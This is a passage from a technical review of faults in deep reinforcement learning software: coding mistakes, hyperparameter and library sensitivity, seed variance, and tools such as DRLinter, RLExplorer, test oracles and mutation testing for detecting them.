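| Hopper | 2,692 | 3,007 |

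The median change in score across the five robots was close to zero, but the humanoid lost 97% of its score. A developer who tested only on HalfCheetah would have concluded that the delayed copy was unnecessary.

### Gradients that reach the wrong network

In many actor-critic methods, one network (the actor) chooses an action and another (the critic) estimates its value. The program trains the critic to match its targets, then updates the actor to raise the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The gradient for the actor's update has to pass through the critic, but the program should change only the actor's weights in this step.

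If the program also updates the critic during the actor's update, it can raise the estimate by making the critic predict higher values. The actor's logged objective then improves while the return does not. The opposite mistake is to stop the gradient at the action, so the actor receives no gradient and cannot learn. Both mistakes can also occur outside reinforcement learning, for example in generative adversarial networks, where one network is trained using another's output.

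A third mistake is to let gradients flow into the target. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, the estimated value of the next state is 10 and the current estimate is 9. The target is 10.9, so the current estimate is 1.9 too low. If the program can adjust the two estimates separately and uses a step size of 0.05, a correct update raises the 9 to 9.19 and leaves the 10 unchanged. With gradients flowing into the target, the update also lowers the 10 to about 9.81, only because the estimate for the previous state was too low.

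*Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore tells programmers to calculate the target with gradients switched off. Forgetting to do this causes the most damage when the same network produces both the estimate and the target. If a separate target network supplies the next-state value and the optimiser does not update that network, the omission wastes memory and time but does not change the learning step.

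### Normalising too few advantages

PPO programs often subtract the average from the advantages in a batch and divide by their standard deviation. With two samples, this erases all information about the size of the advantages. Advantages of 0.001 and 0.002 become −1 and 1, and so do 1 and 100, so a tiny random difference influences the policy as much as a large real one.

With a single sample, the numerator is zero. Depending on how the library defines the standard deviation, the result is either zero, so the policy learns nothing from that sample, or NaN ("not a number"). A NaN in the loss can spread to every weight in the network. A single-sample batch can occur by accident if a program collects 2,049 steps and divides them into batches of 64, because one step is left over.

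Advantages are specific to reinforcement learning, but the same arithmetic weakness affects batch normalisation, a common technique in ordinary neural networks, when batches are very small.

### Outputs that cannot reach the right value

In CartPole, with γ at 0.99, an agent that balances the pole for 200 steps has a discounted return of about 87. A network with a sigmoid output layer cannot produce that value because its output cannot exceed 1.

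Restricting the outputs with a sigmoid also affects how the agent ranks actions. Every step in CartPole gives a reward of 1, so the target is exactly 1 when the episode ends and more than 1 otherwise. Training therefore pushes every output towards 1, even for bad actions. The sigmoid is almost flat near 1, so gradients shrink and the agent can hardly distinguish one action from another. An output function that cuts off negative numbers causes the opposite problem in MountainCar, where each step gives a reward of −1 and every value should be negative.

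Any neural network that predicts numbers can have an output layer with the wrong range. A developer with a fixed dataset can look up the largest label before training, but the range of returns is harder to foresee because it depends on γ and on how well the agent performs. In CartPole, an output capped at 10 would be enough for the agent that was stuck at 9, whose discounted return was only about 8.6, but the cap would become a fault once the agent started to improve.

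## Algorithm settings, library differences and random seeds

A DRL program can fail even when its code is correct. The settings may not suit the task, the library may implement the algorithm differently from other libraries, or the random seed may be unlucky. The symptoms often look like those of a coding mistake.

### Too little data to learn from

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on simulated robot tasks for 10 million steps per run. The program collected 8,192 steps for each round of training, so each run had about 1,220 rounds. A developer who stops a similar program after 100,000 steps has given it only 12 rounds, and may mistake the effect of too little training for a bug.

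The rollout length is the number of steps per round. With 128 steps instead of 8,192, the same budget allows 64 times as many rounds, but each contains much less information. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the only reward comes at the end, about seven in eight of the 128-step rollouts contain no reward.

Tanaka and Mahmood's DQN agents took 80,000 steps before they started training, a tiny part of a 50-million-step run on an Atari game. If a developer copies this setting into a 50,000-step experiment on CartPole, the program finishes without training the agent and raises no error.

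Settings that work for one task can fail on a similar one. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a PPO agent learned perpendicular and diagonal parking with one group of settings, but the same settings failed on parallel parking, even with a reward adjusted for that task. The agent needed different learning rates, larger experience buffers and batches, and longer training to do about as well as on the first two tasks. A developer who tried only the first settings could easily have concluded that the new reward was at fault.

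### Measuring sensitivity to settings

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied 11 settings of PPO, eight of DQN and seven of SAC, with five seeds for each value. The tasks included small control problems, grid worlds and simulated robots. In 119 of 126 cases, the gap in performance between a setting's best and worst values was larger than the best value's standard deviation. Some of these gaps are unavoidable, because any wide enough range contains bad values. One or two settings had most of the influence in each task, but they differed between tasks, so a developer who tunes only the learning rate will sometimes miss the settings that matter most. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. On Pendulum, the most important setting was the clip range, which limits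 how far the policy can move in one update.

Average performance mostly changed smoothly as a setting moved away from its best value, but results for individual seeds were erratic, so it is easy to choose a setting that did well by luck. Eimer and colleagues used three automatic methods to choose settings, then trained with the chosen settings on ten new seeds. The methods were random search; DEHB, which tries many settings in short runs and continues the promising ones; and PB2, which trains several agents side by side and can adjust their settings during training. Cost in the table is the negative of the return, so lower is better.

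| Method and task | Tuning seeds | Cost on tuning seeds | Cost on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB, PPO on Acrobot | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| PB2, SAC on Pendulum | 1 | 78 | 841 |
| Random search, PPO on Acrobot | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search, PPO on Acrobot | 3 | 88 | 99 |

More tuning seeds did not always help. With DEHB on Acrobot, the cost on new seeds rose to 465 when the method used ten tuning seeds. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder. The costs on new seeds also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 580 for PB2. The researchers recommend testing on seeds not used for tuning and giving every algorithm in a comparison the same tuning budget.

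These results do not give a single figure for how much an algorithm depends on tuning. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose one. They count 16 settings in DQN, 25 in its successor Rainbow and 34 in the later Agent57, even without those that describe the network. To compare tasks, they rescale the results in each one so that the 5th percentile scores 0 and the 95th scores 1. An algorithm's sensitivity, Φ, is then:

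Φ = average score with the best settings for each task − average score with the best single group of settings for all tasks

Suppose there are three groups of settings and two tasks:

| Settings | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A developer who tunes for each task uses A on the first and B on the second, for an average of 0.85. The best single choice for both tasks is C, which averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.15.

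Adkins and colleagues used this measure to compare ordinary PPO with six versions that normalise the observations, the advantages or the value targets. They varied four settings with five values each, which makes 625 combinations. They ran each version 200 times with every combination on each of five simulated robots, for more than 4.3 million runs in total.

None of the six versions both performed better and needed less tuning, although researchers often add normalisation hoping to reduce tuning. All three ways of normalising advantages raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, and for two of them the sensitivity rose by more than the score. These two therefore did better than ordinary PPO when tuned for each task but, by the formula, worse when each algorithm used its best single group of settings for every task.

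The measure depends on which tasks and values the researchers choose. Adding easy tasks, on which every setting does well, makes an algorithm look less sensitive. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that testing too few values can make an algorithm look sensitive when it isn't, or miss its best performance. Adkins and colleagues tested learning rates a factor of ten apart, so they may have missed some good values. They also ignored combinations of values that made an algorithm diverge in more than 10% of runs, although a developer may well choose one of those.

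Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity but take very different amounts of work to tune. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count how many settings a developer must tune for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some versions of PPO, tuning a fourth setting added little to the score, while for others each additional setting brought a similar gain.

Tuning can also change which algorithm looks best. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on 114 fixed datasets, so the agents did not collect their own data. For most algorithms, they trained 200 policies per dataset. After tuning, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ across the 49 datasets used for this comparison. Simple imitation of the recorded actions, which often ranks near the bottom in published comparisons, also became much more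 competitive. The untuned results came from the original authors' code and the tuned ones mostly from library versions, so part of the change may come from the code rather than the tuning.

### The same algorithm in different libraries

Concern about such differences dates back to at least 2020, when Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with an older algorithm, TRPO. *How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, cites their work as evidence that small implementation differences can change the results. In 2022, Huang and colleagues listed 37 implementation details of PPO. One is normalising advantages within each batch, which Adkins and colleagues later found to raise both performance and sensitivity.

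Many researchers still treat implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that did so. To test this assumption, they first trained five implementations of DQN on three Atari games with the same settings. Most performed worse or varied more between runs than Google's Dopamine, which the creators of DQN had endorsed as accurate.

The code of Dopamine and Stable-Baselines3 differed in two ways. DQN takes a stack of recent frames as input, and some of these are missing at the start of an episode. Stable-Baselines3 replaces the missing frames with copies of a frame, while Dopamine uses zeros. Stable-Baselines3 also starts reducing exploration immediately, whereas Dopamine waits. These differences are only possible explanations, because Hundal and colleagues did not test them separately.

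The full study took about 10,000 GPU hours. In the main experiment, Hundal and colleagues trained five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, five times per game, with settings close to those of the original paper. They scaled the results so that random play scores 0 and a professional human tester scores 1. Half of the runs with Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's original Baselines scored above 1, but fewer than 15% of those with RLlib and Tianshou did.

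Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to a misleading code example in their repository. Anyone who followed the example could have had the same trouble, but the low scores are not evidence that Tianshou's learning algorithm is wrong. Nobody has explained RLlib's low scores, and Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have configured RLlib incorrectly.

The three better implementations performed about equally overall but differed significantly in nine games. With 56 games and the usual 5% threshold, about three such differences would be expected by chance. Four of the nine differences remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The table shows average scores over five runs for four of the nine games.

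| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with the others' time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| DoubleDunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| ChopperCommand | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |

Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL ended an episode after 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, while Baselines allowed more. When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same limit, the significant differences disappeared in Atlantis, DoubleDunk and Tennis. In Atlantis, part of the original gap may reflect the extra time Baselines had to collect points. The libraries also limited and averaged gradients differently, but switching these features off did not remove the gaps. After Hundal and colleagues reported their results, developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more differences,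 in timeouts and value clipping, that could explain the gaps in the other six games.

Hundal and colleagues then repeated part of a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, which had recommended settings for the DDPG algorithm on HalfCheetah. They used the Stable-Baselines3 version of DDPG, again with five runs for each value.

| Setting | Original conclusion | Result with Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
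| Network | Layers of 400 and 300 units are best | Two layers of 100 units do about as well |
| Reward scale | Unscaled rewards are best | No clear winner |
| Batch size | 128 is best | 128 is best |

They say the first two outcomes flipped, which overstates the change a little, because in both cases a clear winner became a tie. Five runs may also be too few to detect a modest advantage. But a developer who followed the original advice with this library might not get the promised benefit.

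Janssens compared PPO, SAC and TD3 in Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. The libraries could largely match the published results, but the same settings sometimes led to significantly different performance in different libraries. The ranking of the algorithms stayed mostly the same across libraries when the settings matched, but not when each library used its own defaults. Researchers can therefore reduce the problem by taking all the algorithms they compare from one library and setting every option explicitly.

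### How much depends on the seed

Janssens also used five runs per experiment and considers this a low number. Henderson and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2018 and, according to Janssens, showed that two groups of runs from the same experiment can have very different results.

Tanaka and Mahmood measured this variation with 100 runs of PPO and SAC on each of 59 simulated robot tasks. Their measure leaves out the top and bottom 5% of runs:

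spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) ÷ (maximum return − minimum return)

For comparison, they trained ordinary neural networks 100 times each to recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs and detect objects. The largest spread they report for supervised learning was 5%. The table gives averages for four DRL algorithms, including TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which plan with a learned model of the environment.

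| Algorithm | Spread in return over the whole run | Spread over the last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC2 | 18% | 17% |
| TD-MPC | 12% | 11% |

These averages cover 21 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out another 27 in which at least one algorithm did badly even in its better runs, because an algorithm that always fails has a spread near zero.

The comparison with supervised learning is not exact. A good classifier recognises almost every digit, so its accuracy can vary only a little, whereas the return over a whole run also depends on how quickly the agent learned. But the gap is just as clear in the last 100,000 steps, so differences in learning speed cannot fully explain it.

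The results often do not follow a bell curve. PPO failed to swing up a pendulum in 30% of its runs. Suppose a successful run scores 800 and a failed run 0. The average is then 560, which no run achieves. The standard deviation is about 367, so a chart showing the average plus or minus one standard deviation covers 193 to 927. This range excludes every run that failed and includes scores that never occur. The standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average, is only 37 after 100 runs and could make the program look reliable. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend plotting every run and highlighting the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

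Comparing programs on only a few seeds can show a false difference or miss a real one. Using the same numbers, suppose the correct program fails in 30% of runs and a fault raises this to 60%. A developer trains each program a few times and compares the average scores.

| Runs per program | Chance that two identical correct programs differ by at least 200 points | Chance that the faulty program does as well as the correct one or better |
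|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 30% | 25% |
| 10 | 22% | 12% |
| 20 | 12% | 3% |

With three runs of each version, a developer will see a difference of at least 200 points about two times out of three even if nothing has changed, and will miss a serious fault about one time in three. Reporting only the best runs, which Janssens criticises, makes faults even harder to detect. If someone trains the faulty program ten times and reports the best three runs, there is an 83% chance that all three succeeded.

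Janssens cites Colas and colleagues, who call for at least 20 runs when researchers compare two algorithms with a common statistical test, the bootstrap. Hundal and colleagues would have needed about four times as many runs in their main comparison to meet that standard. But they had 280 runs per implementation across the 56 games, so their overall ranking is much more reliable than their results for single games.

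### Algorithms that work on one benchmark and fail on another

More seeds and more tuning do not help if the task violates the algorithm's assumptions. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* investigates a failure of MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which trains networks to predict the next state and the reward, then uses these predictions as extra training data for SAC. On OpenAI Gym's robot tasks, MBPO often learns from less experience than SAC alone. The DeepMind Control Suite uses the same physics engine and has similar tasks, but the same researchers had previously found that MBPO did no better than a random policy on seven of 15 of them, even after extensive tuning.

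They traced the failure to two design choices. MBPO's networks learn to predict the state and the reward together, without putting them on a common scale. If a typical error is 10 for one state variable and 0.5 for the reward, a squared-error loss gives the state variable 400 times as much weight. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the networks predicted rewards close to zero. Predictions made up 95% of SAC's training data, so its value estimates became far too low and the policy stopped improving.

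The second problem was that the networks predicted the change in the state instead of the next state. This usually makes learning easier, because most variables change little in one step, but on the humanoid task it made the predictions much less certain.

The repair normalises each target separately and predicts the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone. With both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks and still did well on six Gym tasks. Much of the diagnosis is based on one task and often a single seed, but the repair was tested with six seeds on every task, which makes the explanation more convincing.

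The missing normalisation could also count as a design fault in MBPO that had not shown up in Gym. Two later algorithms based on MBPO, which limit the use of uncertain predictions, also failed on the humanoid task until the researchers applied the same fix.

Both remaining failures involved a one-legged hopper. Its observations include a contact sensor whose reading changes abruptly when the foot touches the ground, and MBPO's networks predict such changes poorly. Without this sensor, the repaired algorithm matched SAC at standing but not at hopping.

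Developers already know some of the links between tasks and algorithms that the researchers' proposed taxonomy would record. For example, the algorithm TD3 works well when rewards are frequent but fails when they are sparse, unless the developer adds a technique that relabels failed attempts with the goals they happened to reach. A complete list would be hard to write in advance. The effect of the hopper's contact sensor, for instance, became visible only after the researchers had fixed the two larger problems.

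Omi and colleagues take a more statistical approach, with a tool that recommends algorithms for a new task based on the characteristics of its environment and dataset. Such a tool can help a developer choose which algorithm to try first without knowing why another would fail, but repairing the other algorithm still requires a diagnosis.

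## Tools that detect these faults

Researchers have built several tools to help developers diagnose poor training results. DRLinter analyzes the source code, RLExplorer monitors training, and a test oracle based on control theory examines trained agents. Two others, RLMutation and µPRL, insert faults to check whether a developer's tests would detect them.

### Checking the code before training

Nikanjam and colleagues built DRLinter alongside their 2021 taxonomy. It converts the source code of a DQN program that uses TensorFlow and OpenAI Gym into a graph, without running the program. One part of the graph represents the environment, with nodes for starting, stepping and resetting it. The other part represents the agent, with nodes for the Q-network, the target network, exploration and the settings.

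DRLinter then applies a separate rule for each type of fault it covers. Each rule lists what the graph must contain and what it must lack for the fault to be present. The rule for a missing step, for instance, matches an environment that the program starts but does not step afterwards. If the pattern fits, the rule adds a node with the fault's code to the graph. When no more rules apply, DRLinter lists the faults it has marked. This took 1.7 seconds per program on average.

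For the first test, one researcher wrote a correct DQN program for CartPole, and another inserted faults modelled on those in the taxonomy. DRLinter found the faults in all 15 resulting programs. On six real programs from Stack Overflow, it missed a quarter of the known faults but reported no false ones (75% recall, 100% precision). The paper's abstract gives these percentages for all 21 programs, but its results section gives them for only the six real ones.

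Both figures are based on only six programs. Three had the same type of fault, a poor exploration rate. A fourth was the Breakout program that never closed its environment, a fault that produced an error message anyway. All six were faulty, so the precision of 100% does not show how often DRLinter would raise a false alarm about a correct program. One of the faults it missed was an unsuitable activation function in a Pong program, which it could not detect because the graph leaves out the details of the neural network.

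Reading code works best for finding parts that are missing or in the wrong place. A rule can establish that a program never explores, but not that its exploration rate is too high, because that depends on the task. Nikanjam and colleagues therefore expect developers to inspect the code when a report concerns exploration, and to decide on the correction themselves. DRLinter's rules do not depend on a particular library, but its converter does, so programs that use other libraries need a new one.

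### Monitoring a training run

RLExplorer, by Bouchoucha and colleagues, runs alongside the program during training. It records rewards, actions, states and network weights. The developer adds a line of code to record values it cannot find automatically, such as the exploration rate. RLExplorer checks these records at regular intervals, and when it finds a symptom, it displays a warning with possible causes. Some checks apply to the first or last 20% of episodes, because behaviour that is normal early in training can be a sign of a fault later.

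| What it monitors | What triggers a warning |
|---|---|
| Environment | Random actions produce invalid numbers, or already earn the maximum reward |
| States | Observations fall outside the range −10 to 10, or repeat late in training |
| Actions | The agent repeats the same action more than ten times |
| Exploration rate | The rate changes too abruptly (a second derivative above 0.22) |
| Rewards | The agent is stuck at a low reward in the last 20% of episodes |
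| Target network | The program does not copy the weights when a copy is due |
| Network outputs | Predictions for the same states change too much between two updates |
| Learning targets | The program's targets differ from those that RLExplorer calculates |

Developers can change the limits, and sometimes need to. A good MountainCar agent has to push in the same direction many times in a row, which could trigger the warning about repeated actions. The limits may also miss faults. An agent whose exploration rate halves every three episodes hardly explores, but if the program records the rate once per episode, its second derivative never exceeds about 0.05, well below the limit of 0.22. Other checks might still catch the resulting low reward.

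To test RLExplorer, Bouchoucha and colleagues collected 426 Stack Overflow posts that had code and an accepted answer. They could use only 11 of the programs, which contained 12 faults. RLExplorer's warnings matched the accepted answer for ten of the 12, which is the reported 83%. With so few faults, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 95%. One of the two misses was a wrong calculation of discounted rewards, although RLExplorer gave more general warnings about that program. The other was missing activation functions in the Pong program where DRLinter had also missed a fault. RLExplorer added 16% to the running time on average.

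RLExplorer also gave warnings about problems that the posts did not mention. In the CartPole program that never explored, it reported abnormal randomness in the agent's choices and high uncertainty in the network, which both fit the known fault. Bouchoucha and colleagues judged the extra warnings relevant overall, but they did not measure how often RLExplorer gives false ones. False warnings could be a serious problem because the tool has 24 checks specific to reinforcement learning. If each check gave a false warning in 5% of fault-free runs, independently of the others, 71% of those runs would have at least one.

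### How much RLExplorer helped developers

Bouchoucha and colleagues also asked 15 practitioners to debug a DQN program for CartPole with five inserted faults. Two faults were in the starting values of the network's weights and biases. The other three made the program choose actions with the target network, fail to update that network, and reduce exploration too quickly. The researchers had marked where the faults were, so participants only had to work out what was wrong.

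Each participant worked on a program for 15 minutes without RLExplorer, then for another 10 minutes on the same program with it. They diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults without the tool and a further 3.13 with it. The reported 3.6-fold improvement is the ratio of these two averages. Six participants found no faults without the tool, and by the end seven had found all five.

All participants worked by hand first, so they already knew the program when they started using RLExplorer. A control group that continued by hand for the last ten minutes would have shown how much this helped. Familiarity probably does not explain most of the gain, since participants working at their earlier pace would have found only about 0.6 more faults in that time. The choice of faults matters more, because RLExplorer had checks relevant to all five. The study therefore measures how useful the tool's warnings are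 when it covers the fault, and provides little evidence about programs whose fault lies in the reward or the simulator.

### Testing an algorithm on problems with known solutions

In software testing, an oracle is a procedure for deciding whether a program's output is correct. A low return doesn't prove that reinforcement learning software is faulty, because the task may just be hard. *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by generating tasks that are guaranteed to have a good solution.

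Their method comes from Lyapunov's theory of stability. Suppose a system's state is a single number x, and its next value is 1.2x + u, where u is the controller's action. Without any action, x keeps growing. With the controller u = −0.7x, the next value is 0.5x, so the system settles towards zero. The quantity x² then falls to a quarter of its value at every step. Control theory calls a quantity that always falls in this way a Lyapunov function, and describes it as a kind of energy. For systems with several variables it has the form:

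V(X) = XᵀPX

X is the list of state variables, and P is a matrix that standard software can calculate from the system and its controller.

The oracle takes an implementation of a reinforcement-learning algorithm as its input and tests it in four steps:

1. It generates 20 random systems, each with a known stabilising controller and energy function.
2. It turns each system into an environment whose reward rises as the state approaches zero and its energy falls.
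3. It trains an agent in each environment with the software under test.
4. It places each agent in 800 random states for one step and counts how often the energy falls.

An agent passes if the energy decreases in a large enough share of states, and the software passes if enough agents pass. The developer has to choose both thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the oracle on 56 faulty and 56 correct versions of three algorithms from Stable-Baselines3 (A2C, PPO and TD3). For comparison, three people with computing degrees judged recordings of agents trained with the same 112 versions on two standard tasks.

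| Required share of states / agents | Faulty versions flagged | Correct versions flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 75% | 45 | 15 | 77% |
| 97.5% / 75% | 36 | 2 | 80% |
| 95% / 75% | 34 | 0 | 80% |
| 90% / 25% | 20 | 0 | 68% |
| Human panel | 38 | 38 | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues consider the first setting the best overall because it has the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. But it flagged every version of TD3, faulty or correct, which made it useless for that algorithm and accounted for all 15 of its false alarms. The 95% setting raised no false alarms and would be a better choice for most developers, although it caught only eight of the 22 faulty versions of PPO.

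Even this result may be too favourable. The 56 correct versions were three original programs and 53 copies with harmless instructions added, so the test covers only three substantially different programs. Zhang and colleagues also compared 15 threshold combinations on the same versions they used for the reported results, and they describe choosing thresholds as an open problem.

The human panel was a weak baseline. It did no better than guessing, flagging 38 faulty versions and 38 correct ones. The rules contributed to this, because a version counted as faulty if just one of its six recordings was judged abnormal. If a person wrongly judged 15% of normal recordings abnormal, a correct version would have a 62% chance of being labelled faulty.

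The oracle is most useful to people who write or modify algorithms. It supplies its own environments and rewards, so it cannot find a fault in the developer's reward function or simulator. On average, testing one version took a little over an hour on a laptop.

### Inserting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing, the method behind Gou and Lu's experiments with inserted faults, measures the quality of tests. A test "kills" a mutant, a version of the program with an inserted fault, if it fails because of that fault. If no test kills the mutant, the tests are too weak to detect the fault. Developers can check a verifier in a related way, called fuzzing, by feeding it altered answers.

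In reinforcement learning, a test is usually an environment with particular properties or a particular starting state. It is difficult to decide whether a test has killed a mutant, that is, detected a deliberately inserted fault, because two agents trained with the same correct program can also perform differently. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of deciding. Its tool, RLMutation, has 11 mutation operators, each of which inserts a type of fault. Some corrupt what the environment returns, for example by adding noise to the reward. Others imitate coding mistakes, such as failing to store the end of an episode, and others change the network's activation function or optimiser.

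They trained 20 agents with each original program and 20 with each mutant, using PPO, A2C and DQN on CartPole and LunarLander. Their three criteria were:

- Paired ratio: the mutant agent earns less than 90% of the original agent's average reward in at least 80% of pairs.
- Reward test: a statistical test finds a sufficiently large difference between the rewards of the two groups.
- Distance test: the rewards of mutant agents differ more from those of original agents than the original agents' rewards differ among themselves.

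| Mutant | Pairs below 90% | Paired ratio | Reward test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO, missing terminal state | 5% | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| CartPole, A2C, noisy reward | 25% | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| LunarLander, A2C, no discounting | 45% | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| LunarLander, DQN, noisy reward | 60% | Survives | Survives | Survives |

A test suite's score can therefore depend on the criterion as well as the tests. The last mutant survived all three, although it did clearly worse than the original in 60% of pairs. Tambon and colleagues suggest that the original agents varied too much for the distance test to detect the difference.

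They also created more test environments by varying the masses in CartPole and the gravity and engine power in LunarLander. By the reward test, all of these environments killed the same six mutants, including a wrong loss function and a missing state update. Such mutants are of little use for comparing tests, because even a poor test kills them. Tambon and colleagues then combined pairs of less obvious faults. Six of the 12 double mutants they judged by the reward test were harder to catch than their parts, meaning that fewer environments killed the double mutant than killed at least one of its two single mutants. This is a concern for real programs, which often contain several faults.

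### How µPRL decides that a mutant is dead

Thomas and colleagues derived 15 mutation operators from their own taxonomy and implemented eight in µPRL. Each changes one setting: the discount factor, the rollout length, the start of learning, the training budget, the entropy coefficient, the minimum exploration rate, or one of two settings for updating the target network. The researchers left out operators that need separate code for each task, such as one that makes the reward sparse.

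µPRL uses the same paired comparison that Thomas and colleagues used to judge exploration rates. For each altered setting, it compares ten pairs of agents, each made up of an original and a mutant that share a seed. It runs both agents on test episodes and counts their successes and failures. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a difference at least that large if both agents were equally likely to fail. µPRL counts the mutant as killed if this probability is below 5%. Suppose each agent plays 50 episodes and the original fails two. In a two-sided test, a mutant that fails nine survives (p = 0.051), while one that fails ten is killed (p = 0.028).

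After discarding the pairs in which the original agent was weaker, µPRL considers the altered setting killed if this rate is at least one half:

killing rate = killed pairs ÷ (all pairs − discarded pairs)

Suppose the original agent is weaker in two of the ten pairs, and the tests kill five of the mutant agents in the other eight. The killing rate is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%, so the mutant counts as killed. If the tests killed only three, the rate would be 37.5% and the mutant would survive.

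Discarding pairs makes the rule less strict than it looks. Suppose a harmless change is tested on a task where any training run has a 30% chance of failing completely. µPRL counts the 21% of pairs where only the mutant agent fails as killed and discards the 21% where only the original fails, so the expected killing rate is about 27%. If the runs fail independently, the rate reaches one half about 11% of the time with ten pairs. Using the same seed for both runs may reduce this problem, but a changed setting can still make them diverge. Thomas and colleagues checked their verdicts with another statistical method, and the two methods gave the same verdict 88% of the time.

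µPRL also removes two kinds of mutant before scoring any tests. It treats a mutant as probably equivalent to the original if the mutant survives even on the starting states that the agents saw in training. It treats a mutant as trivial if the mutant fails in more than 90% of the training episodes in which the original succeeds.

### µPRL against RLMutation

A good mutant should survive easy tests and die in hard ones. To measure this, Thomas and colleagues built a weak and a strong test generator. The weak one took 200 random starting states and kept the 50 in which the original agent stayed most firmly in control. The strong one used a neural network to pick starting states in which the agent was likely to fail. The mutation score (MS) of a generator is its average killing rate, and sensitivity measures the gap between the two:

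sensitivity = (MS_strong − MS_weak) ÷ MS_strong

If the weak generator scores higher, the sensitivity is set to zero. For example, the scores for PPO on LunarLander with an altered entropy coefficient were 0.10 and 0.78, so the sensitivity was (0.78 − 0.10) ÷ 0.78, or 0.87. The table gives averages over all operators that could be scored.

| Task and algorithm | µPRL: weak tests | µPRL: strong tests | µPRL: sensitivity | RLMutation: sensitivity |
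|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0 |
| CartPole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | Not tested |

RLMutation's sensitivity was close to zero because even the weak tests killed between 83% and 100% of its mutants. µPRL's mutants were subtler, at least on LunarLander, so they were more useful for telling strong tests from weak ones.

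The comparison favours µPRL in some respects. Thomas and colleagues removed trivial mutants from µPRL's results and chose the altered value closest to the original, but report no such selection for RLMutation. Each tool also used its own criterion for killing a mutant. The difference in sensitivity therefore reflects the selection and the criteria as well as the operators.

Sensitivity can also overstate how good the tests are. On Humanoid with SAC it reached its maximum of 1, but the strong tests had an average killing rate of only 17%. The strong generator trained a separate network to predict the failures of each mutant it tested. A developer looking for an unknown fault has no labelled mutant of that fault to train such a network on, so ordinary tests would probably do worse.

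### Faults that strike a trained agent

An agent can fail even though its program and training were correct, for example because a motor breaks. In *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) define the task of finding the cause. A diagnosis program receives the agent's policy, a simulator of normal behaviour and a record of the states the agent passed through. It first estimates how well the record fits the policy and the simulator. If the fit is too poor, it has to identify which actions went wrong, and possibly how.

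Diagnosis can be simple in a predictable environment. If the policy chose "right" and the simulator predicts cell 5, but the agent ended up in cell 4, the action failed. On slippery ground, where a move normally ends in the wrong cell a third of the time, one such observation is weak evidence of a fault, but ten in a row would have a probability of only about 1 in 59,000 without one. Diagnosis is harder still if the fault is intermittent, the policy chooses actions at random, or parts of the record are missing.

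Natan and colleagues provide recorded runs from seven environments, including CartPole, Taxi and Pong, in which a simulated fault replaces some of the agent's actions with others. They have not yet tested a diagnosis method on these recordings. The method they describe would need a reliable simulator, because a difference between the simulator and the real system could lead to a false diagnosis of a broken motor.

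### Tools tested on familiar faults

*Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviewed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, 57% of them from 2023 and 2024. It found that researchers rely on simple tasks, that test oracles are underdeveloped, that randomness makes fault detection inconsistent, and that validation in real applications is lacking. Tests of the tools described here also relied on simple tasks. All of DRLinter's synthetic programs used CartPole, as did nine of the 11 Stack Overflow programs in RLExplorer's test.

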